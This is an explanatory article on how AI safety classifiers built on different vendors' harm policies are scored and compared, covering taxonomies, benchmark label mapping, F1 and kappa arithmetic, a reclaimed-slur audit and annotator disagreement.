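# Comparing safety classifiers built on different harm policies

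## Safety classifiers, harm policies and the scores that rank them

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images as safe or unsafe under a harm policy, a set of rules that defines unsafe content. Chatbot developers run safety classifiers on what users type and what the chatbot writes back, and online platforms run similar models on posts. These classifiers are also called guard models, guardrails or moderation models. Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and OpenAI have all released at least one, and public leaderboards rank many of them by a single number. Each maker trains its classifier on examples that follow its own policy, but the benchmarks use labels based on other policies. A gap between two classifiers on a leaderboard may therefore reflect differences between policies as much as how well each classifier applies its own.

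### What goes in and what comes out

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described a classifier from Meta that many later ones resemble. Its input is a list of harm categories followed by a conversation. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. Because Llama Guard is a language model, it assigns a probability to each word it might output first, and the probability of "unsafe" serves as a score between 0 and 1.

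OpenAI's moderation service for developers returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. OpenAI advises developers to treat these scores as signals for their own application's policy and warns against using them to block content automatically.

To turn a score into a decision, developers set a threshold, and any score above it counts as "unsafe". A lower threshold catches more harmful content but raises more false alarms. Developers choose different thresholds. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier of that name, sets 0.5 for users' prompts and 0.8 for a chatbot's replies.

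Judging a prompt and judging a reply are separate tasks. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. The inputs also differ. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, developers using Llama Guard 4 must leave out the reply when judging a prompt, but include the prompt as context when judging a reply. Some rules make sense for only one of the tasks. The policy in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a category that applies only to prompts, covering jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its instructions.

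*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added a third judgment, whether the reply refuses the request. In the paper's example, a programmer asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). If a chatbot misreads the question and declines to discuss violence, it has failed the user, but a classifier that checks only for harm would miss the failure because the reply is harmless.

### Policies and taxonomies

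A taxonomy is the list of harm categories that a policy uses, such as violence, hate or self-harm. A policy also needs what Inan and colleagues call risk guidelines, which set the line between allowed and unsafe content within each category. Two companies can both list "self-harm" and disagree on whether a frank description of an eating disorder belongs under it. Inan and colleagues point out that even policies with identical taxonomies can still differ in what they allow. A policy's strictness is how mild a case of a given harm can be and still count as unsafe.

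*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed format for full policies, with a definition of the harm, lists of violations and exceptions, and examples of borderline cases. Many policies in use are shorter. Some give only category names with a sentence each, so annotators or the classifier must determine the rest of what counts as harmful on their own.

A fixed-policy classifier learns its policy during training, so changing the rules requires retraining. A policy-steerable classifier takes a written policy as input along with the content. The two types can overlap, as in Llama Guard, which Meta trained on one set of categories but which also accepts new ones in its input.

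### From a policy to a leaderboard number

A leaderboard score is the result of many steps, starting with the benchmark builder's harm policy, which outsiders often cannot read. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that most public benchmarks either do not disclose the guidelines their annotators received or give instructions as thin as "label hate speech".

Annotators then apply the policy to each item. They do not always agree, so the builder must aggregate their judgments into a single label. For their test set, Rao and colleagues collected judgments from three annotators on each of 1,725 pairs of prompt and reply. They kept the majority answer and dropped items on which no two annotators agreed, which could happen because annotators were allowed to answer "unsure". They then ran GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on the set and inspected by hand the items where its output differed from the chosen label.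 The resulting "safe" or "unsafe" label is the reference label, against which every classifier is scored. Some benchmarks don't use annotators. If a builder collects only requests written to be harmful, every item counts as unsafe without further judgment.

The classifiers' outputs need conversion too. When a classifier uses labels other than safe and unsafe, *UniGuard* (2026) maps them onto those two so that the scores can stand side by side. For services that return a score per category, Inan and colleagues take the highest one:

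score(item) = max over categories *c* of score(*c*, item)

An item counts as flagged if its score in any category exceeds the threshold, even if the annotators saw harm in a different category. A classifier can therefore be marked correct for flagging a harmful item when its reason falls outside the benchmark's policy.

Bassani and Sanchez (2024) reduced the labels in all 40 *GuardBench* datasets to safe and unsafe because they found no generally accepted taxonomy to map them onto. They judged that the datasets share a broad sense of what is unsafe despite differences in labelling. That is plausible for a request for bomb-making instructions, but much less so for borderline content, where policies differ.

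### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 prompts, of which the reference labels mark 100 as unsafe. The share of unsafe items is the base rate, here 10 percent. A classifier produces these results:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Reference label: safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 of 125, or 0.64. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which sits closer to the lower value than an ordinary average does:

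F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the labels, is much higher here, at 93.5 percent. But a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 90 percent on this set while missing every unsafe prompt. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which introduces a classifier for Chinese, prefers F1 because accuracy is misleading when the numbers of safe and unsafe items are unbalanced.

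F1 also has a weakness, because it changes with the base rate. On 500 unsafe and 500 safe prompts, the same classifier, which catches 80 percent of unsafe items and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, makes 400 correct flags and 25 false ones. Precision rises to 0.94 and F1 to 0.86, though the classifier has not changed. Base rates in the datasets that Bassani and Sanchez collected range from 7 percent to 100 percent. A trivial classifier that flags everything would get an F1 of about 0.13 at 7 percent and 0.67 on a balanced set. It would get a perfect F1 where every item is unsafe, and in those cases Bassani and Sanchez report only recall.

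F1 also depends on the threshold. One alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. Inan and colleagues used it as their main measure. Bassani and Sanchez rejected it, arguing that it gives precision too much weight and recall too little. It also requires probabilities, which some commercial classifiers do not provide.

### The average

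Most leaderboards then average over several benchmarks. For example, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, gave each classifier the same 7,232 prompts from three datasets: WildGuardTest, the test set of Rao and colleagues; ToxicChat, which consists of real messages to a chatbot; and XSTest, which consists of hand-written prompts, many of them safe but containing alarming words. It converted the classifiers' answers to safe or unsafe, calculated F1 on each dataset's own labels, and averaged the three results with equal weight. XSTest, with 450 prompts, therefore counts as much as ToxicChat, with 5,083. Equal weighting keeps the largest dataset from dominating, but it also determines how much each dataset's policy contributes to the final score.

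The GuardBench leaderboard likewise ranks classifiers from IBM, NVIDIA, Meta and Google by a single average F1 score. That average combines six scores: one from English conversations, one from English prompts, and four from German, French, Italian and Spanish translations of those prompts. Five of the six scores therefore depend on the labels for one pool of prompts, and on whatever policies shaped those labels.

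Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two scores as comparable only if they share the dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold rule and test software. It does not require the classifiers to have learned the same policy in training.

### One item, two policies

A user asks a chatbot for a paragraph of a war novel, and the reply describes a soldier bleeding to death after a bayonet charge. OpenAI defines its violence category as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". Read literally, this definition covers the paragraph. In OpenAI's own example, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. Meta's corresponding category covers content that "enables, encourages, or excuses the commission of violent crimes". The paragraph does none of these, so it is safe under that category.

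Both rules are reasonable. An app for young children has good reason to exclude depictions of killing, and a writing tool that blocked them would be useless to many novelists. Whether a classifier is wrong to flag the paragraph depends on which rule is used to judge it.

A few such items can reorder a ranking. Suppose that, among the 1,000 prompts, 25 of the 45 false alarms from the classifier in the table, A, were requests for violent fiction of this sort, which the annotators had labelled safe. Classifier B makes the same decisions as A except that it lets those 25 requests pass. B has 20 false alarms, a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.80, ahead of A's 0.71. If the annotators then follow the rule against depictions and relabel the 25 requests as unsafe, A's flags on them become correct and its F1 rises to 0.84. The same requests become misses for B, and its F1 falls to 0.71, even though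 neither classifier's decisions have changed.

Benchmark builders can test models on cases where policies conflict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs one image with two policies that require opposite decisions and gives credit only when a model gets both right.

### Three questions a comparison can answer

"Which classifier is better?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different test.

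The shared-policy question is which classifier best applies a common policy. To answer it, a tester writes the policy down, has annotators label every item under it, and gives every classifier the same policy text. A fixed-policy classifier is at a disadvantage because it cannot take in rules that differ from those it learned. It may get a low score simply because it was trained on a different policy.

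The own-policy question is which classifier applies its own policy best. Answering it requires a separate set of labels for each classifier, made under that classifier's policy. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on data labelled under its own taxonomy, and separately tested how well it adapts to other taxonomies. An own-policy test is a fair check on whether developers built what they intended, but a poor basis for ranking classifiers, because a narrow policy with obvious violations is easier to apply than a broad one full of exceptions. *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta's model card for a later version, says that comparison is "not straightforward as each model is built on its own policy".

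The user-policy question is which classifier best fits the rules of a particular user, such as a school, a game company or a publisher. To answer it, the test labels must follow that user's policy, and the test items should resemble the user's traffic, including its base rate of harmful content. Bassani and Sanchez acknowledge that they did not test classifiers on policies different from those their makers supplied, such as more permissive ones. Artificial Analysis concludes that there is no single best guardrail and advises buyers to weigh the consequences of missing harmful content against those of blocking safe requests. That advice helps buyers choose between a cautious classifier and a lenient one, but it does not help if their definition of harm differs from the one behind the labels.

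The three questions can have different answers for the same pair of classifiers. Classifier A might apply a rule against depicting violence almost without error, while classifier B applies a rule against encouraging violence less accurately. A does better on the own-policy question, but a publisher of war novels should still prefer B if B's mistakes do it less harm than A's correct blocking of battle scenes. If both classifiers can read a written policy, answering the shared-policy question requires testing them on the same one.

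An average score over existing benchmarks doesn't exactly answer any of the three questions. It measures how well a classifier agrees with a mix of the benchmark builders' policies, weighted by the averaging method. The resulting ranking may be a good guide for users whose own rules are close to that mix, but they can only check how close by reading the benchmarks' policies, where these are published.

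## How harm policies differ from one vendor to the next

Harm policies differ in which categories they contain, what they prohibit within each category, what a classifier must judge, and which exceptions they allow.

### Which categories exist

ShieldGemma, a classifier from Google, has four categories: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information. Llama Guard 3 has fourteen, including defamation, elections and the abuse of tools that run code. Qwen3Guard has nine. One of them, "politically sensitive topics", covers deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. WildGuard's developers sorted its training data into 13 categories, but the classifier reports only whether a text is harmful.

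Even one vendor's categories change between versions. Meta used the code S10 for self-harm in Llama Guard 2 and uses it for hate in versions 3 and 4.

The table compares five classifiers on hate and self-harm. Much of its wording comes from *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026), which collects category definitions from 17 safety taxonomies. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) gives further detail on the hate clauses, and *LLaMA Guard 4*, a page from QCRI, a research institute in Qatar, reproduces Meta's longer self-harm clause.

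| Classifier | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Responses that "demean or dehumanize people" for sensitive personal characteristics | Responses that enable, encourage or endorse suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |
| ShieldGemma | Content that targets people's identity or protected attributes, including racial slurs; positive references to a group are allowed | No separate category; "Dangerous Content" includes harm to oneself |
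| OpenAI | Content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on race, gender, religion, sexual orientation and other traits; a separate category adds violence | Three categories: content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm; a speaker's stated intent; instructions |
| WildGuard | "Toxic Language / Hate Speech", with no published definition | No category of that name; the closest is "Mental Health & Over-Reliance Crisis", also undefined |
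| Qwen3Guard | No separate category; hate speech is one item under "Unethical Acts" | Content that advocates, directly encourages or details methods for self-harm, suicide or dangerous activities |

### Where the line runs

A memoir passage describing how the narrator cut herself at sixteen falls under OpenAI's self-harm category, which includes depictions. It may fall outside Llama Guard's, which requires the text to enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. Qwen3Guard's category also covers fewer depictions than OpenAI's, but its "dangerous activities" could cover a guide to climbing tower blocks without ropes, which few people would call self-harm.

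Hate clauses differ most on mild cases. Qwen3Guard's list of unethical acts includes stereotypes, insults and offensive language, so the remark that women are bad drivers is a violation. The word "demean" in Llama Guard's clause probably covers it too. Under OpenAI's clause, an annotator would have to decide whether the remark expresses or promotes hate, and could reasonably say no.

### What the classifier judges

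Harm policies can judge a message by its topic, the user's intent, or the help given. For example, a history student might ask a chatbot how nineteenth-century anarchists made their bombs, and the chatbot might describe the movement without giving a recipe. A policy based on topic could classify both messages as unsafe. A policy based on intent would classify the question as safe if the student's purpose was clear, and a policy based on the help given would classify the reply as safe.

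Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, comes close to judging by topic. Its violence category covers "language related to physical actions intended to hurt, injure, damage, or kill". Anthropic's usage policy, which sets rules for customers rather than for a classifier, focuses on intent throughout. For example, it bans using its models to develop weapons. Llama Guard's definitions mostly concern helping with or approving of harmful acts. They describe "responses", but the classifier also judges prompts, so the reader has to work out what the equivalent violation would be for a prompt.

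Qwen3Guard has separate rules for prompts and replies. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the prompt rules are meant to catch questions that "raise potentially harmful topics" as well as attempts to get an unsafe answer. The reply rules cover harmful information or advice that the chatbot actually delivers. The student's question might therefore count as unsafe while the answer counts as safe.

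Egal and Taskin coded 174 categories by what they describe. They found 104 about a model's output, 25 about the user's intent and 15 about the user's own situation or the effect on the user; 30 were too vague to code. In the classifiers already in service, only OpenAI's category for stated self-harm intent concerns the user's own safety. A child's message telling a chatbot that an adult is hurting her fits no category in any of the 17 taxonomies, even though many of them prohibit content that promotes child abuse. But the figure of 104 probably overstates the focus on output, because it includes all four ShieldGemma categories, whose definitions begin by describing what a prompt must not contain or request.

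### Which exceptions apply

Many borderline cases depend on a policy's exceptions. ShieldGemma allows positive references, so a post that celebrates a religious minority is not a violation. Perspective API, an older Google service that scores comments, has a "severe toxicity" score designed to react less to friendly swearing. Its separate profanity score has no such allowance.

Qwen3Guard handles some of these cases with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The operator decides whether to treat that content as safe or unsafe, so Qwen doesn't have to write an exception for every setting. However, the classifier has no single policy until the operator makes that choice.

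### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Members of a targeted group sometimes reclaim a slur, using it among themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang tested how Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation model handle reclaimed slurs. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (against gay men) and the b-word (against women). At least five annotators from the targeted group judged each post, assuming that its author also belonged to the group. They chose whether the slur expressed pride, was another kind of in-group use, or was neither. Chance and Chang merged the first two answers into "reclaimed", treated the third as "derogatory", and gave each post the majority label. About 59 percent of the posts were labeled reclaimed.

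The classifiers do not normally label posts as derogatory or not, so the researchers converted their outputs. They counted a post as derogatory if Llama Guard called it unsafe, if WildGuard called it a harmful request, or if ShieldGemma's score exceeded 0.5. They also report prompting OpenAI's system for a label and a reason. OpenAI's moderation service returns only flags and scores, so those labels may have come from a chat model used alongside it. The service's hate and harassment scores are better evidence than those labels of how OpenAI's policy works in practice.

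Agreement with the annotators was poor, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the four moderation systems, four general-purpose models and Perspective API, and it was negative for nearly every system on the n-word. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one. Its accuracy was 0.37, whereas labeling every post reclaimed would have given about 0.59. Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate. OpenAI's model often gave reclaimed posts raised hate and harassment scores, yet gave many derogatory uses of the b-word a hate score near zero.

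The policy clauses explain only some of this. Chance and Chang argue that a reclaimed slur does not demean or dehumanize anyone, so Llama Guard's hate clause should not cover it. If they are right, Llama Guard is misapplying its own policy when it flags one, and the flag does not reflect a policy difference. OpenAI's clause on expressing or promoting hate can also be read to allow reclaimed use. ShieldGemma's clause is ambiguous because it prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a group. WildGuard has no published definition to check its flags against.

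Chance and Chang also changed ShieldGemma's policy to state that reclaimed language is not a violation, and the model's F1 for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average violation score fell for derogatory posts too, by 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.13 and 0.15. The change mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient towards both kinds of post, which raised its F1 because most of the posts were reclaimed.

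The comparison is also somewhat unfair because annotators assumed that the author was a member of the group, while Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma received no such information. Without it, a human moderator might flag some of the same posts. WildGuard was also built for conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. The audit is good evidence that these systems handle reclaimed slurs badly on social media, but weaker evidence that any one of them misapplies its policy.

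### Mapping one taxonomy onto another

To compare classifiers category by category, a benchmark builder has to map each vendor's categories to a common set. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this for RabakBench, a benchmark of 5,364 texts in Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. RabakBench has six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct. All except insults and physical violence have two severity levels.

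The mapping works like this:

1. Read each vendor's definition and choose the RabakBench category or categories closest in meaning. Llama Guard's "Violent Crimes", for example, becomes violence plus illegal misconduct.
2. Set aside vendor categories with no counterpart, such as privacy, elections and jailbreaks.
3. Run the classifier and translate its flags into RabakBench categories.
4. Compare the result with the reference labels, either within each category or simply on whether the classifier flagged the text at all.

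Chua and colleagues mapped the categories of 11 classifiers in this way and tested two more, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. WildGuard's only label to map was a general "unsafe". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a policy-steerable classifier, was the only one of the 13 to receive RabakBench's own taxonomy as its policy. Its average F1 of 0.82 was one of the two highest, but it was not also run under a different policy, so it is unclear how much the taxonomy helped.

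Mapping one taxonomy onto another goes wrong when the two divide the same harm differently. RabakBench divides self-harm by urgency, with suicidal thoughts at level 1 and ongoing or imminent self-harm at level 2. OpenAI separates stated intent from instructions. Chua and colleagues mapped intent to level 1 and instructions to level 2, but OpenAI's intent category also covers people who say they are harming themselves now, which is level 2 in RabakBench. On the Singlish texts, OpenAI's F1 was 0.65 for level 1 and 0.14 for level 2, and some of that gap may come from the mapping.

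Merging categories also loses information. Qwen3Guard's "Unethical Acts" maps to mild hate, insults and mild misconduct, so a correct flag on a personal insult can also count as a false alarm for hate.

A classifier can look incompetent when its policy lacks the category being tested. Llama Guard has no category for insults, so the researchers used its defamation category, which Meta limits to verifiably false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation. An insult like "You're so dumb" doesn't meet that definition. On insults in Singlish, Llama Guard 3 got an F1 of 0.01 and Llama Guard 4 got 0.03. ShieldGemma's "Dangerous Content" category does include harm to oneself, but the researchers mapped it only to misconduct, so ShieldGemma has no self-harm score.

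Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is imprecise and rely mainly on the yes-or-no comparison, which largely avoids the problem of split and merged categories. Categories missing from a classifier's policy can still affect its score, because a text labelled unsafe only for an insult counts as a miss if Llama Guard marks it safe. RabakBench's rules even treat swearing about a long queue as misconduct, which Llama Guard's policy does not list. Because 76.6 percent of the texts are unsafe, a baseline classifier that flagged everything would get a yes-or-no F1 of about 0.87, higher than the average of any of the 13 classifiers.

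Low scores can have causes other than policy. WildGuard's F1 fell from 0.79 on Singlish to 0.02 on Tamil translations with the same labels. The policies had not changed, so the drop points to poor translations or to WildGuard's weakness in Tamil.

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues did not compare their small classifiers with ShieldGemma or IBM's Granite Guardian because the differences would "reflect the mapping rather than the models". They still had to map their own test data onto seven harm categories. The harm labels on 441 of the 6,802 test prompts matched none of the seven, and the researchers did not measure how well the mapped labels matched human judgment.

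### One public taxonomy for everyone

A shared taxonomy would make much of this mapping unnecessary. The main candidate is AILuminate v1.0, a list of 12 hazards from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The working group behind it included people from industry, universities, policy and civil society. Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that results can be compared across systems and cited only if they use a public standard rather than a home-made taxonomy. A shared taxonomy also helps builders combine datasets, and *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) used AILuminate's to bring several sources into one Arabic benchmark. One source, X-Safety, mixed types of harm with methods of attack, and ten of its 14 categories ended up under "Others".

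Several vendors have adopted some form of the taxonomy. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on a version with 13 hazards and added the category for code tools. The thirteenth hazard, elections, is not in AILuminate v1.0. Abdelnasser and colleagues note that other organizations still use their own definitions, which makes comparison harder.

Two policies can use the same category name but define it differently. Llama Guard's "Specialized Advice" covers responses that contain specialized financial, medical or legal advice. In SalamahBench's version of the taxonomy, the category covers harmful or unqualified advice without proper disclaimers. A chatbot that recommends a dose of a painkiller and tells the user to check with a doctor breaks the first rule as written, but probably not the second. Abdelnasser and colleagues then dropped the category because automated classifiers could not check disclaimers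 reliably.

Cruz Filho and colleagues widened the same category to include other harms presented as advice. Every model they tested did badly on it, with an F1 of roughly 0.20 on the full test set. A model with 8 billion parameters did as badly as one with 4 million, so the researchers blame the definition rather than the models' capacity. That is plausible, but the small models were trained on labels produced by the large one and could have learned its mistakes.

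Definitions of hate also differ. Llama Guard's covers demeaning or dehumanizing people, while SalamahBench's covers expressing hatred, inciting violence or promoting discrimination. "Malays are always late", one of RabakBench's examples of discriminatory speech, is demeaning, but annotators could disagree on whether it expresses hatred. Cruz Filho and colleagues combine hate with defamation, so their score for that category cannot be compared with a score based on either definition. Both teams also judge users' prompts by definitions written for a chatbot's responses.

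Some differences are deliberate. RabakBench treats abuse about someone's sexuality as an insult because it takes its protected traits from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, which do not list sexuality. OpenAI's hate clause includes sexual orientation. A common taxonomy could put both rules under the same heading, but the category scores would not be comparable until one of the rules changed. Sharing the complete rules, with definitions, exceptions and borderline examples, and labelling the test data under them would therefore be better.

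Chakrabarti and colleagues found that many benchmarks do not publish the instructions their annotators received. Egal and Taskin could find only names, without definitions, for all 13 categories of WildGuard and all 13 of Safe-Child-LLM, a benchmark for chatbots that talk with children. Chua and colleagues used three language models to label RabakBench's texts by majority vote, and they published the full instructions, which conflict with their own paper. The paper criticizes classifiers for treating "jump down MRT track" as a sign of self-harm, since Singaporeans commonly use the phrase, which refers to the city's metro, to express frustration. Yet the instructions include a remark about failing exams that contains the same phrase as an example of suicidal thoughts, so a classifier that flags the phrase may well agree with the reference label.

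## Why people disagree about what is harmful

Annotators who work from the same policy still disagree on many items, and better instructions remove only some of this disagreement. A benchmark's reference labels therefore depend partly on who judged each item, and a classifier can lose points for contradicting a label that other annotators would have reversed.

### Slips, unclear wording and differing values

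*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement: failures to carry out the task, unclear policy wording, and differing values.

Annotators can slip, or fail to carry out the task, because of a moment's inattention or a misunderstanding. For example, many datasets show a user's prompt and the chatbot's reply together. An annotator asked to judge only the reply may mark a polite refusal as unsafe because the request was vile.

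When a policy is worded unclearly, even careful annotators have to decide for themselves what it covers. For example, if a policy prohibits "offensive language" without mentioning quotations, one annotator may allow a history lesson that quotes a racist speech while another flags it.

People who understand the question in the same way can still disagree because their values differ. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Seventy percent of Black raters chose "unsafe", compared with 36 percent of White raters. The researchers suggest that generations of racial violence made Black raters more sensitive to the reference. Some of those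 who chose "safe" may have missed it, which would be a mistake rather than a difference in values.

Each source of disagreement needs a different remedy. Training and quality checks reduce slips, and clearer rules settle questions of wording. When values differ, someone has to decide whose view the policy should follow. But wording and values are hard to separate completely. Oesterling and colleagues cite a rule that a chatbot's output should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". This is vague, and making it precise in any way would favor some people's idea of equality over others'.

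In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. Her term covers only plausible labels, so it excludes annotators' mistakes.

### Evidence that tells them apart

Careless raters can often be identified. When Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations for *DICES Dataset* (2023), they dropped 19 of 123 raters for signs of poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

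Researchers can also ask the same annotator about the same item again. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends this check and finds that language researchers rarely report it. A random slip is unlikely to happen twice on one item, but a person who has misunderstood the task will repeat the error, so a consistent answer may still be a mistake.

A benchmark builder can test whether the wording of the instructions causes disagreement by rewriting them and checking whether agreement rises. If people keep disagreeing in the same direction under shared instructions and can give coherent reasons, a difference in values is a more likely explanation.

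Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found such disagreement among three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists shared a detailed rubric and practised with it for 90 minutes, but only about 27 percent of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. Psychiatrist A gave a higher rating than psychiatrist C in 52 percent of comparisons and a lower one in 15 percent. They differed most on whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 on this criterion, and explained in an interview that a reply earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

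Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement could not resolve such differences. The interviews do show that the psychiatrists have different ideas of good care, but some of the gap in their scores comes from the rubric's wording. If the rubric had specified whether a reply must include an explicit reminder, A and C would probably have given much closer scores, even if one of them thought the rule was wrong. With three psychiatrists, the study can show that experts sometimes differ in this way, but not how often.

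Researchers can use statistical models to look for one-sided disagreement in larger pools of annotators. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) assume that each group of annotators has its own correct label for every item, and that each annotator either gives that label or answers carelessly. Their model estimates the group labels and each annotator's reliability together. In a test on simulated annotators, 80 percent from a majority group and 20 percent from a minority, its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct label for everybody. However, the simulation was built on the same assumptions as the model. In real data, an annotator who sincerely disagrees with their group would look careless.

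### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Disagreement also depends on what annotators are asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply a written rule whatever they think of it, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own view.

Labels that apply a policy's rules have different uses from labels that record annotators' opinions. RabakBench's rule classes abuse about someone's sexuality as an insult, so an annotator should answer "not hate" even if she personally finds the post hateful. A platform can use her rule-based label to identify which category of its policy the post breaks, and her opinion to help predict how users would feel about the post. A classifier that followed the rule perfectly would lose points if a benchmark tested it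 against her opinion.

If two people applying a rule disagree, one of them has made a mistake or the rule has a gap, and the benchmark builder should find out which. When people are giving their own opinions, their disagreement may be what the builder wanted to learn. But an opinion survey needs a representative sample, which Röttger and colleagues say can take dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item.

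To test the effect of instructions, researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. One group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group made the same judgement with only a short definition. Average agreement was 74 percent in the opinion group, 94 percent with detailed guidelines and 73 percent with the short definition.

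Detailed rules thus removed most of the disagreement over labels, though the annotators may have kept their different opinions about the posts. The control group, which received only a short definition, agreed no more than the group asked for its opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little instruction fall back on their own views. If so, when a benchmark's annotators are told only to "label hate speech", their labels reflect their opinions, even if the benchmark's builders present the labels as applications of a policy. Three annotators per item are also too few to measure those opinions well.

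### Cohen's kappa

Percentages of agreement can mislead, because two annotators who label most posts safe will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own overall rate of "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random.

Suppose that annotators A and B label 100 posts:

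| | B: unsafe | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: safe | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 posts, so p_o is 0.85. By chance, both would label 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the posts "unsafe" and 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 "safe", so p_e is 0.65.

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

In other words, A and B achieved 57 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance. If both had labelled half of the posts unsafe, p_e would have been 0.50, and the same 85 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Kappa therefore changes with the base rate, as F1 does.

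Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two annotators. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, it was 0.20 for personal opinions, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. The opinion group's 74 percent agreement was only slightly better than the roughly 67 percent that its kappa implies would have occurred by chance.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) describes high agreement as a sign that annotators share an understanding of their guidelines. Such agreement is not evidence that annotators with other guidelines would choose the same labels. For example, two panels might label the same 100 passages: 40 battle scenes from novels, 10 calls to attack somebody, and 50 recipes. One panel applies a policy against depicting or encouraging violence, and the other applies a policy against only encouraging it. If nobody makes a mistake,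 kappa within each panel is 1. The first panel labels 50 passages unsafe and the second labels 10, so they disagree on the 40 battle scenes and agree on the other 60 passages. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa between the panels is only 0.20.

### DICES

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, too few to show whether groups of people judge differently. DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, has far more raters per item. They judged the chatbot's last reply in conversations where people had tried to provoke it into unsafe replies.

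One part of the DICES dataset, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States. The other part, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 American raters. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 unreliable raters from this second group, leaving 104.

The plan for DICES-350 was to recruit 120 raters in 12 groups of equal size, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. The final pool had 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters, of whom 57 were women and 47 were men. The groups were much less even when race and ethnicity were combined with age. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) lists only two White raters among the 28 millennials.

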